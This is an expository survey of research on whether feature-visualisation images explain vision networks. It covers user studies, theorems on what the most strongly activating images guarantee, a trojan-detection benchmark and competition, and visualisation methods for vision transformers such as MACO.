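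### Covering part of a photograph

The Tübingen group ran its 2021 experiment because reviewers and audiences had asked about causes. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that people who know what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how interfering with that cause affects the response. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants chose which copy activated the unit more.

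The example in the instructions paired a unit whose synthesised images look like birds with a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water. Covering the bird should lower the unit's activation a lot, while covering the dog should hardly change it. In the real trials, a program used a square to cover part of the image, tried it in every position, and kept the two positions that gave the highest and lowest activation. The square's sides were 40% as long as the image's, so it hid 16% of the picture.

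The experiment used 18 channels, two from each of nine InceptionV1 layers. Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthesised images;
- nine photographs;
- five photographs and four synthesised images;
- nine photographs, blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit;
- no references at all.

Zimmermann and colleagues started with 323 crowd workers and analysed the responses of the 50 in each condition who passed checks on attention and understanding. Workers in the conditions with references had to answer all four trials in a practice block correctly before they could start.

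Participants scored 68 ± 4% with synthesised images, 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% with no references. If synthesised images showed people the causes and photographs did not, scores with synthesised images should have been clearly higher. The mixed set did no better, so this task also did not support the idea that the two kinds of image work best together.

People could score 60% without references because the photographs contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules for choosing between the copies. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. People who had studied nine synthesised images of the unit did only about five points better than these rules, which use no information about the unit.

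The scores may also be low partly because the task is hard, however good the references are. The blurred photographs directly showed the important region but helped no more than ordinary ones. The study's two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, but in some trials the effects were similar. A large square also cannot cover an eye without covering much of the face around it, so the task would not detect an advantage that depends on such fine distinctions.

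The experiment therefore counts against the claim that these images help people understand causes better than photographs do, at least for coarse changes to an image. It does not settle whether the images are faithful to the network, which researchers later studied with theorems about the images' reliability. It also tested only the 2017 method. The MACO and VITAL teams ran their own user studies of their newer methods.

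### Whether better networks are easier to interpret

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a small network by later standards. A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has room to give each feature its own unit. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested both ideas in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using the original two-photograph task.

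They compared nine networks. InceptionV1 was the smallest, with 6.8 million weights, and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, was the largest, with 89 million. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50, a wider version and one with adversarial training. DenseNet-201 was much deeper than ResNet-50. ViT-B was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it. The last two networks were versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained in the same way as CLIP on 400 million captioned images, while the ordinary versions were trained on about one million ImageNet photographs.

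The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine networks, and the differences were mostly not significant. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and people scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Scores did not rise with a network's accuracy or with how closely its decisions matched people's.

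Synthesised images helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tried them. The researchers left out the two transformers because the only available method for synthesising images for them relied on a step that amounted to random search. Among the other networks, scores seemed to be lower for the more accurate ones. Images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more useful than those from the ordinary one, but photographs were still far more helpful.

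The low scores for newer networks might be due to the visualisation method, whose settings Olah and colleagues had chosen for InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that fixed settings did not carry over well, sometimes not even between two units in the same layer, so they had a program choose the settings for each unit. The program ran the search until progress stalled, and made a unit's images as different from one another as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. This makes the comparison fairer, but the program adjusts only two settings of one method, and the researchers accept that a better method of explanation might change the results.

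So far, people had judged photographs from the very top and bottom of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs. In the first of these tests, the strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than almost all others. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were synthesised images. The researchers checked that the new photographs did not belong to a separate kind of response, and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak near the top. People who did well on the easier task had apparently learned what the few images that activate a unit most look like, but little about how the unit responds to other images.

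Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The researchers released their data as *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (IMI), hoping others would use it to build a program that predicts people's scores. Developers could then train networks to be interpretable without asking people about each unit. The dataset contains every response, with the person's confidence and reaction time, and the images for 767 units. In this data, units that respond to one small area of an image were not reliably easier to interpret, and neither were units that are rarely active.

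*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger and newer group of networks. It tested six vision transformers with 377 people, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants predicted where in a new image a feature would be active, or described what it represents. Four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were less interpretable than ordinary classifiers of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on other tasks.

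### Finding planted triggers

A researcher looking for faults in a network may not have photographs that reveal them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test for this situation. They planted faults called *trojans* in a ResNet-50 by training it further on a few altered or deliberately mislabelled images, so that each trigger would cause a specific wrong answer. Because they knew the triggers, they could check whether an interpretation was right.

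They planted twelve trojans of three types:

- Four triggers were small pictures pasted into an image. A smiley emoji, for example, turned almost anything into "bullfrog".
- Four were visual styles. An image redrawn with the texture of jaguar fur became "vizsla", a breed of dog.
- Four were everyday objects. A fork anywhere in a photograph made the network more likely to answer "cicada".

The pasted pictures and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects worked 31% to 43% of the time. Some triggers worked only on one kind of image. For example, a strawberry produced "goose" only when pasted onto an image of a red wolf.

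For each trojan, participants saw ten images that a method had synthesised for the wrong answer, and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged each method. Four of the nine methods were forms of ordinary feature visualisation. They visualised either the unit for the wrong class or ten hidden units that contribute strongly to it, using either Fourier coefficients or a pattern-producing network to build the images. Most of the others came from research on attacking networks and searched for a patch that produces the wrong answer when pasted into other images, which is closer to how a trigger works.

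The table shows how often people chose the right trigger. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | All twelve | Pasted pictures | Styles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from a generator with adjusted internal values | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
| Real image patches similar to generated ones (SNAFUE) | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
| Class unit, pattern-producing network | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
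| Patch optimised directly | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| Hidden units, pattern-producing network | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| Trojan detector (TABOR) | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Class unit, Fourier | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Hidden units, Fourier | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| All nine methods together | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |

The two rows for the class unit show how much an image prior can matter. Casper and colleagues used the Lucent library for both methods, maximising the same unit in the same network. With the pattern-producing network, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji and 83% the fork. With Fourier coefficients, the figures were 12% and 10%, so someone who saw only those images would probably have missed a fault that the other images made obvious. The Fourier method may have done worse because its usual settings suit InceptionV1, not ResNet-50.

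Pictures of hidden units also did worse than pictures of the class unit when both came from pattern-producing networks. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a combination of units, so pictures of single hidden units include much that is unrelated to the trigger.

No method reliably helped people find the styles. A single method often worked for one trigger and failed for another. For example, everyone shown patches from the retrained generator identified the sandwich, but only 1% identified the fork. People did best on average when they saw the images from all nine methods, though the lead over the best single method was within the margin of error. Casper and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several methods together, because each imposes a different prior.

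These results cannot be compared directly with the Tübingen ones, because nobody in this study saw a plain set of strongly activating photographs. Real faults are also probably harder to find than planted ones, since networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly and a researcher looking for an unknown fault has no list of eight options to choose from. The study used only twelve trojans, so a different selection could noticeably change the averages. Casper and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low score as strong evidence that a method is useless.

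### The 2024 competition

Casper then invited other researchers to beat the 49%. The contest ran from September 2023 to March 2024, with a prize pool of $8,000 according to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the four successful entries, of which only the first set a new record:

1. Yun and colleagues retrained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer without resembling the wrong class.
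2. Moore and colleagues optimised a patch, had CLIP describe it in words, and used a diffusion model to redraw it more clearly.
3. Nicolson synthesised no images. The entry, TextCAVs, lists the words whose concepts affect the tampered network's answer more than an untampered network's.
4. Tagade and Rumbelow used activation maximisation on pixels with a deliberately weak prior, so that the images would stay close to what the network had learned.

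The entry with the weakest prior came last and one with a learned generator came first, but the entries differed in other ways too. Tagade and Rumbelow explain that maximising a class score tends to bring out the ordinary features of the class, which hide a subtler trigger. They changed the objective to reduce this, but it only partly worked. Yun et al. and Moore et al. penalised resemblance to the class. Yun et al. and Nicolson compared the tampered network with a clean one, which an investigator may not have.

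The network contained four more trojans, whose triggers the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports five teams' guesses, made this time without a list of options. Yun's team and Nicolson each found all four, so a method based on words did as well as the best method based on images. Tagade and Rumbelow found three, though their images had helped crowd workers least. Researchers who know a method and can keep experimenting with it may learn more from it than people who see ten finished pictures, but none of the studies with crowd workers measured this.

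## 2023–2024: whether the images describe how networks treat real photographs

The experiments with people measured what viewers learn from a synthesised picture, but not whether a network processes it in the same way as a photograph. A picture might activate the "cat" unit by a route that no photograph of a cat takes, in which case even a careful viewer would learn little about how the network recognises cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on an ordinary network in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024; early workshop version 2023), and worked out what such pictures can guarantee in principle. They also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on photographs. Their other results concern unaltered networks.

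### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a picture for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do, such as units for paws. For each layer of InceptionV1, Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between the activations for

- two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$);
- two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$);
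- a photograph of a class and a visualisation of that class ($s_{\text{vis}}$).

Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks a layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and compares the two rankings. They then rescaled the result:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose that, in some layer, the correlation is 0.30 between two cat photographs, 0.10 between a cat photograph and a pizza photograph, and 0.12 between a cat photograph and a cat visualisation. The score is then (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1. It would be 1 if cat visualisations resembled cat photographs as much as cat photographs resemble each other, and 0 if they resembled cat photographs no more than pizza photographs do.

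Geirhos and colleagues tested only the class units in the last layer, because training gives each of these a known meaning. Since comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, they picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The late rise is only weak evidence that the pictures show how the network treats real photographs, because the search raises the class unit's activation and so must activate some of the units that feed it. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

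### How far the result reaches

That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which tested only the class units of one network, using one recipe. The researchers used the Lucent library and ran each search for 512 steps, a fifth as many as in the original recipe. Pictures of class units also have the most scrambled and duplicated parts. The circuits research relied mostly on pictures of hidden units, which have no known class and therefore no class photographs to compare them with.

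The check compares activations position by position, which probably lowers the score too. A paw in the corner of a visualisation does not match a paw in the middle of a photograph, even though both activate the same channel. The same-class baseline allows for differences in layout between photographs, but photographs rarely scatter an animal's parts across the frame as visualisations can.

In early layers, the scores may also depend on small differences. Edges and colours occur in photographs of everything, so two photographs of cats may be hardly more alike in these layers than a photograph of a cat and one of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues dropped a layer only if its two baselines differed by less than 0.01. A layer whose baselines differ by 0.02 is therefore kept, although an error of 0.01 in $s_{\text{vis}}$ would move its score by 0.5. They smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers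 to reduce such noise, and they accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The low scores in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, are therefore more serious.

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations fail simply because they are unlike the training photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class within each collection much more similarly than it processed visualisations and ImageNet photographs. But this test compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, so it does not show how closely the activations for an unusual image of a cat, such as a drawing,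 match those for an ordinary photograph of one. The researchers also accept that visualisations may be much further from the training photographs than NINCO is.

The check also conflicts with the main argument for synthesising images, which is that they can show what causes a response without the things that usually appear alongside it. A picture of a fish without water should match fish photographs less well, because those photographs also have water in common. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the check almost by definition, yet they are the images most likely to contain misleading context. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading visualisation can also pass, such as a realistic cow on grass for a unit that responds only to grass. They therefore describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a picture.

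*Feature Accentuation* (2024) reused the check and again found low scores for conventional visualisations. Images that began as photographs and stayed close to them scored higher than real photographs.

### What the two extremes guarantee

Even an image that passed the check would show only what activates a unit most strongly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had warned that such an image may not represent the unit's behaviour, and repeated an example from Ferenc Huszár. Suppose a neuron detects random noise by measuring how probable an image is as noise. If each pixel's brightness varies around mid-grey, then mid-grey is the most probable value for every pixel, so the image that activates the neuron most is a plain grey square, even though actual noise looks like television static.

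Geirhos and colleagues turned this worry into theorems. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and gives an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search that finds both extremes, so the user knows

$$\big(x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}\big),$$

the images with the lowest and highest activation and the two activations. The user then has to predict $f(x)$ for other images, by any method at all.

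Without knowing anything else about the function, a user can always guess halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ and be wrong by at most half the range. The first theorem is that for most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error. For every such function, there is another of the same kind, with the same minimum and maximum, on which any method can be wrong by at least half the range.

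Two functions of a single input between 0 and 1 show why. Both $x^{10}$ and $x^{0.1}$ have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so a user who knows only the extremes cannot tell them apart. But at $x = 0.5$, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Any single guess is wrong by at least 0.46 for one of them, and a guess of 0.5 is about as safe as any other. More extreme powers, such as $x^{100}$ and $x^{0.01}$, bring the unavoidable error closer to 0.5.

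The second theorem concerns the easier task of deciding only whether $f(x)$ is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. The same pair of functions shows that this can also fail, since at 0.5 one function is near its minimum and the other is near its maximum.

### Which functions are exceptions

Knowing more about the function might rule out one of the two candidates, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis under different assumptions. In the table, "no" means that the extremes don't guarantee a correct prediction in general, though a prediction may still happen to be right.

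| What the user knows about $f$ | Predict $f(x)$, exactly or to a chosen accuracy? | Tell which extreme $f(x)$ is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
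| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are easy to see, because only one straight line passes through two given points, and a constant function has the same value everywhere.

A limit on how fast the activation can change helps only when it is tight. Suppose the activation rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$. If it can never change by more than 1 per unit of $x$, it must follow the straight line, and the extremes determine every value in between. With a limit of 2, it could stay at 0 until the midpoint and then climb, or reach 1 by the midpoint and stay there, so the user again knows nothing about $x = 0.5$. Networks that resist adversarial examples tend to have lower limits. This fits the finding by Zimmermann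 and colleagues that people learned more from pictures of an adversarially trained network, although a lower limit may still be too high to guarantee anything.

Convexity rules out $x^{0.1}$, because a convex function can't rise above the straight line between its extremes. But $x$ and $x^{10}$ are both convex, and at 0.5 their values are 0.5 and about 0.001. A guess of 0.25 is off by about a quarter of the range for either function, and by the theorem, no method can guarantee an error below a quarter.

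The most surprising "no" is for weighted sums, which are about as simple as a unit can be. Take two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and two units:

$$0.9a + 0.1(1 - b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1a + 0.9(1 - b).$$

Both units are most active when $a$ is fully bright and $b$ fully dark, and least active in the opposite case, so their pictures are identical. But when both pixels are bright, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The pictures show whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much.

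A prior can supply the missing information. In the earlier two-pixel example, penalising extreme pixel values gave the image $(3, -1)$, which exactly matches the weights in $3a - b$. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make predictions reliable for weighted sums, so their theorems do not show that an image prior always makes a picture less faithful.

### Worst cases and ordinary units

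The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't measure how often the pictures mislead in practice. They count a method as failing if it goes wrong on a single image, which could be one that no camera would produce. The result in the row for trained networks is also weaker than it looks, because it allows any training data, and the proof uses data invented to fit each of the two functions. It therefore leaves open whether training on photographs tends to produce units that behave predictably between their extremes.

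Geirhos and colleagues raise this question themselves and call it an open problem. In defence of the theorems, they point out that the counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They also explain how people can beat chance when choosing between two photographs even if the theorems hold. A viewer's way of interpreting pictures may suit the units in that test, but the viewer can't know in advance whether it will suit the next one.

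This is logically correct, but people did better than chance on randomly chosen units from several networks, so ordinary training does seem to favour units whose pictures are informative. But that evidence comes from photographs that activated the units very strongly or very weakly, and accuracy was close to chance for less extreme photographs.

The theory also suggests that pictures should be more useful for units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units that people had scored. Starting from photographs that strongly activated a unit, they ran the usual search and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher scores (rank correlation −0.36). The relation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight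 path, showed no relation to the scores (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, provide better evidence about typical units. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn, ran the network on ImageNet's validation photographs, and recorded how its accuracy and error changed on each one. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the photographs that activate it most:

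| Photographs included | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top photographs matter more than average, especially in the later layers, but most of a channel's effect comes from its responses to other photographs. The measure may exaggerate this somewhat, because it counts helpful and harmful changes alike and many tiny ones can add up to a large total. Even so, lower activations can have a different meaning. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. An image made to maximise that channel would probably show snow, which would be accurate for the maximum but leave out the dogs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, where different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron.

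### Dataset examples and the researchers' advice

A second reply is that few careful researchers rely on synthesised images alone. Geirhos and colleagues themselves repeat the 2017 advice to look at dataset examples too. Such examples help with the path check, since the network processes them as it processes other photographs. But the theorems still apply, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave differently close by. Photographs from the whole range of activations, such as those Cammarata sorted for the curve detector, are a better answer because they show what happens between the extremes.

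Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation. A picture can suggest that a unit detects fur, but a researcher then needs another test, such as measuring the unit's response to photographs with and without fur. They advise against relying on the pictures to audit a model that someone else has trained. They also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the path check on it. For firmer guarantees, they say researchers could either move away from activation maximisation or build networks with a simpler structure, such as more linear ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats the method as interesting for exploration but not necessarily suitable for explaining a model's behaviour.

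An unsigned essay, also titled *Feature Visualization*, gives the same advice because of how researchers developed the recipes. They kept changes that made the pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to adjusting a statistical analysis until the result is significant, which is acceptable for finding ideas but useless for testing them. Clear pictures made this way therefore can't confirm that networks learn features people understand.

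### Images that inhibit a unit

Most pictures show only what excites a unit. A *maximally inhibiting image* lowers the unit's activation as far as possible, and can be found in a collection or synthesised by reversing the search. The theorems already assume that the user has both extremes, so adding the lower one brings no guarantee, but it could still correct a misreading. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) gives the example of a banana detector, which must not respond to duck bills even though they are yellow and curved. A picture of a banana does not show how the network avoids this response.

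The inhibiting image often does not show it either. Because a unit sets any negative total to zero, very different images can all give the same activation:

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Duck | 6 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| Feathers only | 0 | −7 | −7 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for the lowest activation can't distinguish the last three images. Searching for the lowest total before the unit discards negative values picks the feathers, but nothing in that image would have activated the banana detector anyway, so the inhibition makes no difference there. In early layers, the most inhibiting images tend to look like opposites of the most exciting ones, so they are easy to interpret, but in later layers they often look arbitrary.

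*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* therefore proposes looking for images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. In the table, the duck is such an image, because inhibition lowers the unit's output from 6 to 0. These images show what besides its target would activate the unit if the inhibition were missing. They can still be ambiguous, because a polysemantic unit may receive excitation and inhibition from unrelated features.

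The lower extreme is more informative for neurons that are active at rest. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used models of individual neurons in monkeys' visual cortex to screen 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, adjusted to equal contrast, for those predicted to raise or lower each neuron's firing most. Many of these neurons fire even without a preferred stimulus, so an image can push them visibly below their usual rate. Their responses change gradually and almost linearly between the two extremes, and the most activating images alone would cover only half of that range. This is close to the straight-line case in the theorems, where two extremes are enough, but it poorly describes units like InceptionV1's curve detector, which is inactive most of the time.

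## 2019–2026: visualising deeper networks and vision transformers

The 2017 recipe produces worse pictures on deeper and newer networks. Fel and colleagues measured an excess of fine detail in a vision transformer's pictures but did not find it in those from older networks such as VGG. They suspect that the recipe's preference for coarse patterns stops working in very deep networks, and they report that adding more random transformations does not help.

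This describes the failure but doesn't fully explain it, because newer networks differ from VGG in much more than depth. An earlier experiment gives a better clue to the cause, since it changed the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

### Adversarially trained networks

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared two versions of ResNet-50. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which looks for the most harmful small change $\delta$ to each photograph and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered version:

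$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed.

They then ran plain gradient ascent on units in the last hidden layer, with no regulariser. With the ordinary network, the search easily raised the activation, but the images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. With the adversarially trained network, the search produced recognisable patterns. A unit gave the same pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that pattern.

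The two networks differed in the same way under inversion. With the ordinary network, Engstrom and colleagues could match the code of one photograph by making barely visible changes to a completely different one. With the other network, getting close to the target code required changing the image by far more than $\varepsilon$, and the result resembled the target photograph. The resemblance held even for photographs of objects outside the training classes.

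The earlier model neuron, which responds to a coarse shape and a fine texture, helps explain the difference. The shape has a weight of 1, while the texture has a weight of 5 but changes a photograph's score by only about 0.5. An adversary who can move the two features by a Euclidean distance of 1 can lower the score by $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$. If the texture's weight is zero, the score loses about 0.5, but the adversary can lower it by only 1. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the texture's weight, and so its share of the gradient and the picture.

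Both networks have the same layers and strides, so the overlaps behind checkerboard gradients cannot fully explain the noise. Much of it must come from the weights that ordinary training produces. Some of the noise may reflect features the network uses. Engstrom and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial examples may work by changing features that help predict the label, and they warn that a regulariser may suppress useful features.

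Pictures made from adversarially trained networks have been presented as free of the bias that regularisers add. The search itself is free of that bias, but people still chose which changes the network should learn to ignore, so the prior has moved from the search into the training. The pictures also show only what the adversarially trained network responds to, so they are little help in explaining an ordinary one.

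### Patches, attention and random colours

The other option is to improve the search, and vision transformers made this more urgent. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In the common version ViT-B16, a 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patches, each with 768 numbers.

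The network then combines information across patches through *attention*. For each patch, it computes three lists, called the query, key and value. It compares each patch's query with every patch's key and mixes the values, giving more weight to the patches that match best. Attention can therefore combine opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a first-layer convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. After each attention step, a *feed-forward layer* processes each patch separately. ViT-B16 performs this pair of steps twelve times. It also has a "class token", an extra list that belongs to no patch and that the classifier uses to make its prediction.

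DeepInversion, one of the strongest earlier methods for class pictures, could not handle transformers. It relies on averages and variances of activations that many convolutional networks store during training, and transformers do not store them. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, instead changed the image at random during the search. They combined jitter with four other techniques:

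- **Zoom** is a multi-scale search like DeepDream's.
- **Centering** starts with a patch in the middle and extends it outwards.
- **ColorShift** multiplies each colour channel by a random number between about 0.37 and 2.7, then shifts it by a random amount.
- **Ensembling** averages the loss over up to 32 differently recoloured copies.

ColorShift mattered most for making the method easy to use. Without it, a weak total-variation penalty left noise and a strong one caused blur. Adding it meant that the strength of the penalty hardly mattered, and Ghiasi and colleagues could drop the penalty altogether. They suggest that natural colours and textures alone can no longer raise the score, so the search has to produce meaningful content. They tuned the settings on a ResNet-50 and used them unchanged on dozens of other networks.

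Other classifiers recognised the intended class in 77.0% of the pictures made from the transformer ViT B-32, against 35.2% for a method that used DeepDream-style penalties. The advantage disappeared on ResMLP, which has neither attention nor ordinary convolutional filters, with figures of 49.2% and 51.3% respectively. The pictures have unnatural colours, which reveal little about the network. Because zoom and centering both favour one well-placed object, a coherent object in the middle is weak evidence that the network requires one.

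### Which parts of a transformer give clear pictures

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), by the same group, turned to hidden units. The method maximised one hidden unit's activation, summed over all patches, much like the channel objective for convolutional networks. It also used a small total-variation penalty, jitter, ColorShift and random noise that faded during optimisation.

Pictures of single numbers in the queries, keys and values were mostly high-frequency patterns, whereas pictures of feed-forward features were much clearer. Ghiasi and colleagues think this is because the feed-forward layer is wider. ViT-B16 has 3,072 numbers per patch inside that layer but 768 in most other places, so fewer features have to share the same numbers. The way each part computes may also matter. Rotating the queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged, so a single number in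 them need not have a meaning of its own. Each feed-forward feature passes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes it a more natural unit to visualise. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Visualisations of vision transformers progressed from edges and textures in early layers to objects in late ones, as in convolutional networks. This order is less expected in transformers, because their early layers can already draw on the whole image. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) later found a similar order by labelling neurons.

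Ghiasi and colleagues also mapped where each feature was active in photographs. The visualisation of one feature looked like gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, that feature was active on the road but not on the lizard. Activity stayed local in this way until the last layer, where it became nearly uniform. To test this, the researchers applied the final classifier to single patches instead of the class token. It was right 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% using the class token, so almost every patch in the last layer held information about the whole image.

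Researchers noticed that visualisations of transformers had better backgrounds than those of convolutional networks. To test whether transformers also make better use of the background when classifying photographs, they covered the objects in ImageNet images. With only the background visible, normalised top-five accuracy was 31.6% for ViT-B16 and 18.7% for ResNet-50. The transformer also lost less accuracy when they covered the background instead. These results supported the hypothesis, although the covering rectangles did not separate object and background perfectly.

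Removing fine detail from photographs also reduced the accuracy of transformers less than that of ResNets. This is compatible with the excess of fine detail in transformer visualisations, because a network can be sensitive to fine patterns that are usually too weak in photographs to change its predictions.

In CLIP's vision transformers, some features seemed to respond to a theme. One visualisation resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated the feature included skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons. Another visualisation showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated that feature also showed many copies of other objects, so the feature apparently responded to repetition.

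### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

Fel and colleagues wanted to suppress fine patterns without tuning a penalty or using a generator. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a *magnitude*, which is the strength of its stripes, and a *phase*, which sets where the stripes fall. An edge appears where many waves line up, and shifting the same waves at random turns it into a cloudy texture. People recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, therefore sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

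$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[|\mathcal{F}(x)|\big].$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\tau$ a random transformation and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ the inverse Fourier transform. MACO's two transformations are adding noise and cropping the image at random, which keeps about a quarter of it on average.

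Because the magnitudes are fixed, every MACO picture has the same amount of contrast at every frequency, whether the unit responds to a smooth sky or to wire mesh. The search can decide only where the detail goes, so it has to put any surplus somewhere. A transparency map helps to hide this surplus. At each step, the program records how strongly each pixel affects the activation:

$$\alpha = \sum_n \big|\nabla_{x_n} a(x_n)\big|.$$

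It then makes the pixels with low totals transparent. The map needs almost no extra computation, since the search already calculates these gradients.

Fel and colleagues compared 500 class pictures from each of three networks. Their plausibility score measures how far a picture's activations lie from those of real photographs of the class. FID compares the whole set of pictures with the photographs. Lower scores are better on both. The third score is the average share of the pictures that six other classifiers recognised. Each table cell shows MACO first and the 2017 recipe second.

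| Network | Plausibility distance | FID | Recognised by other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

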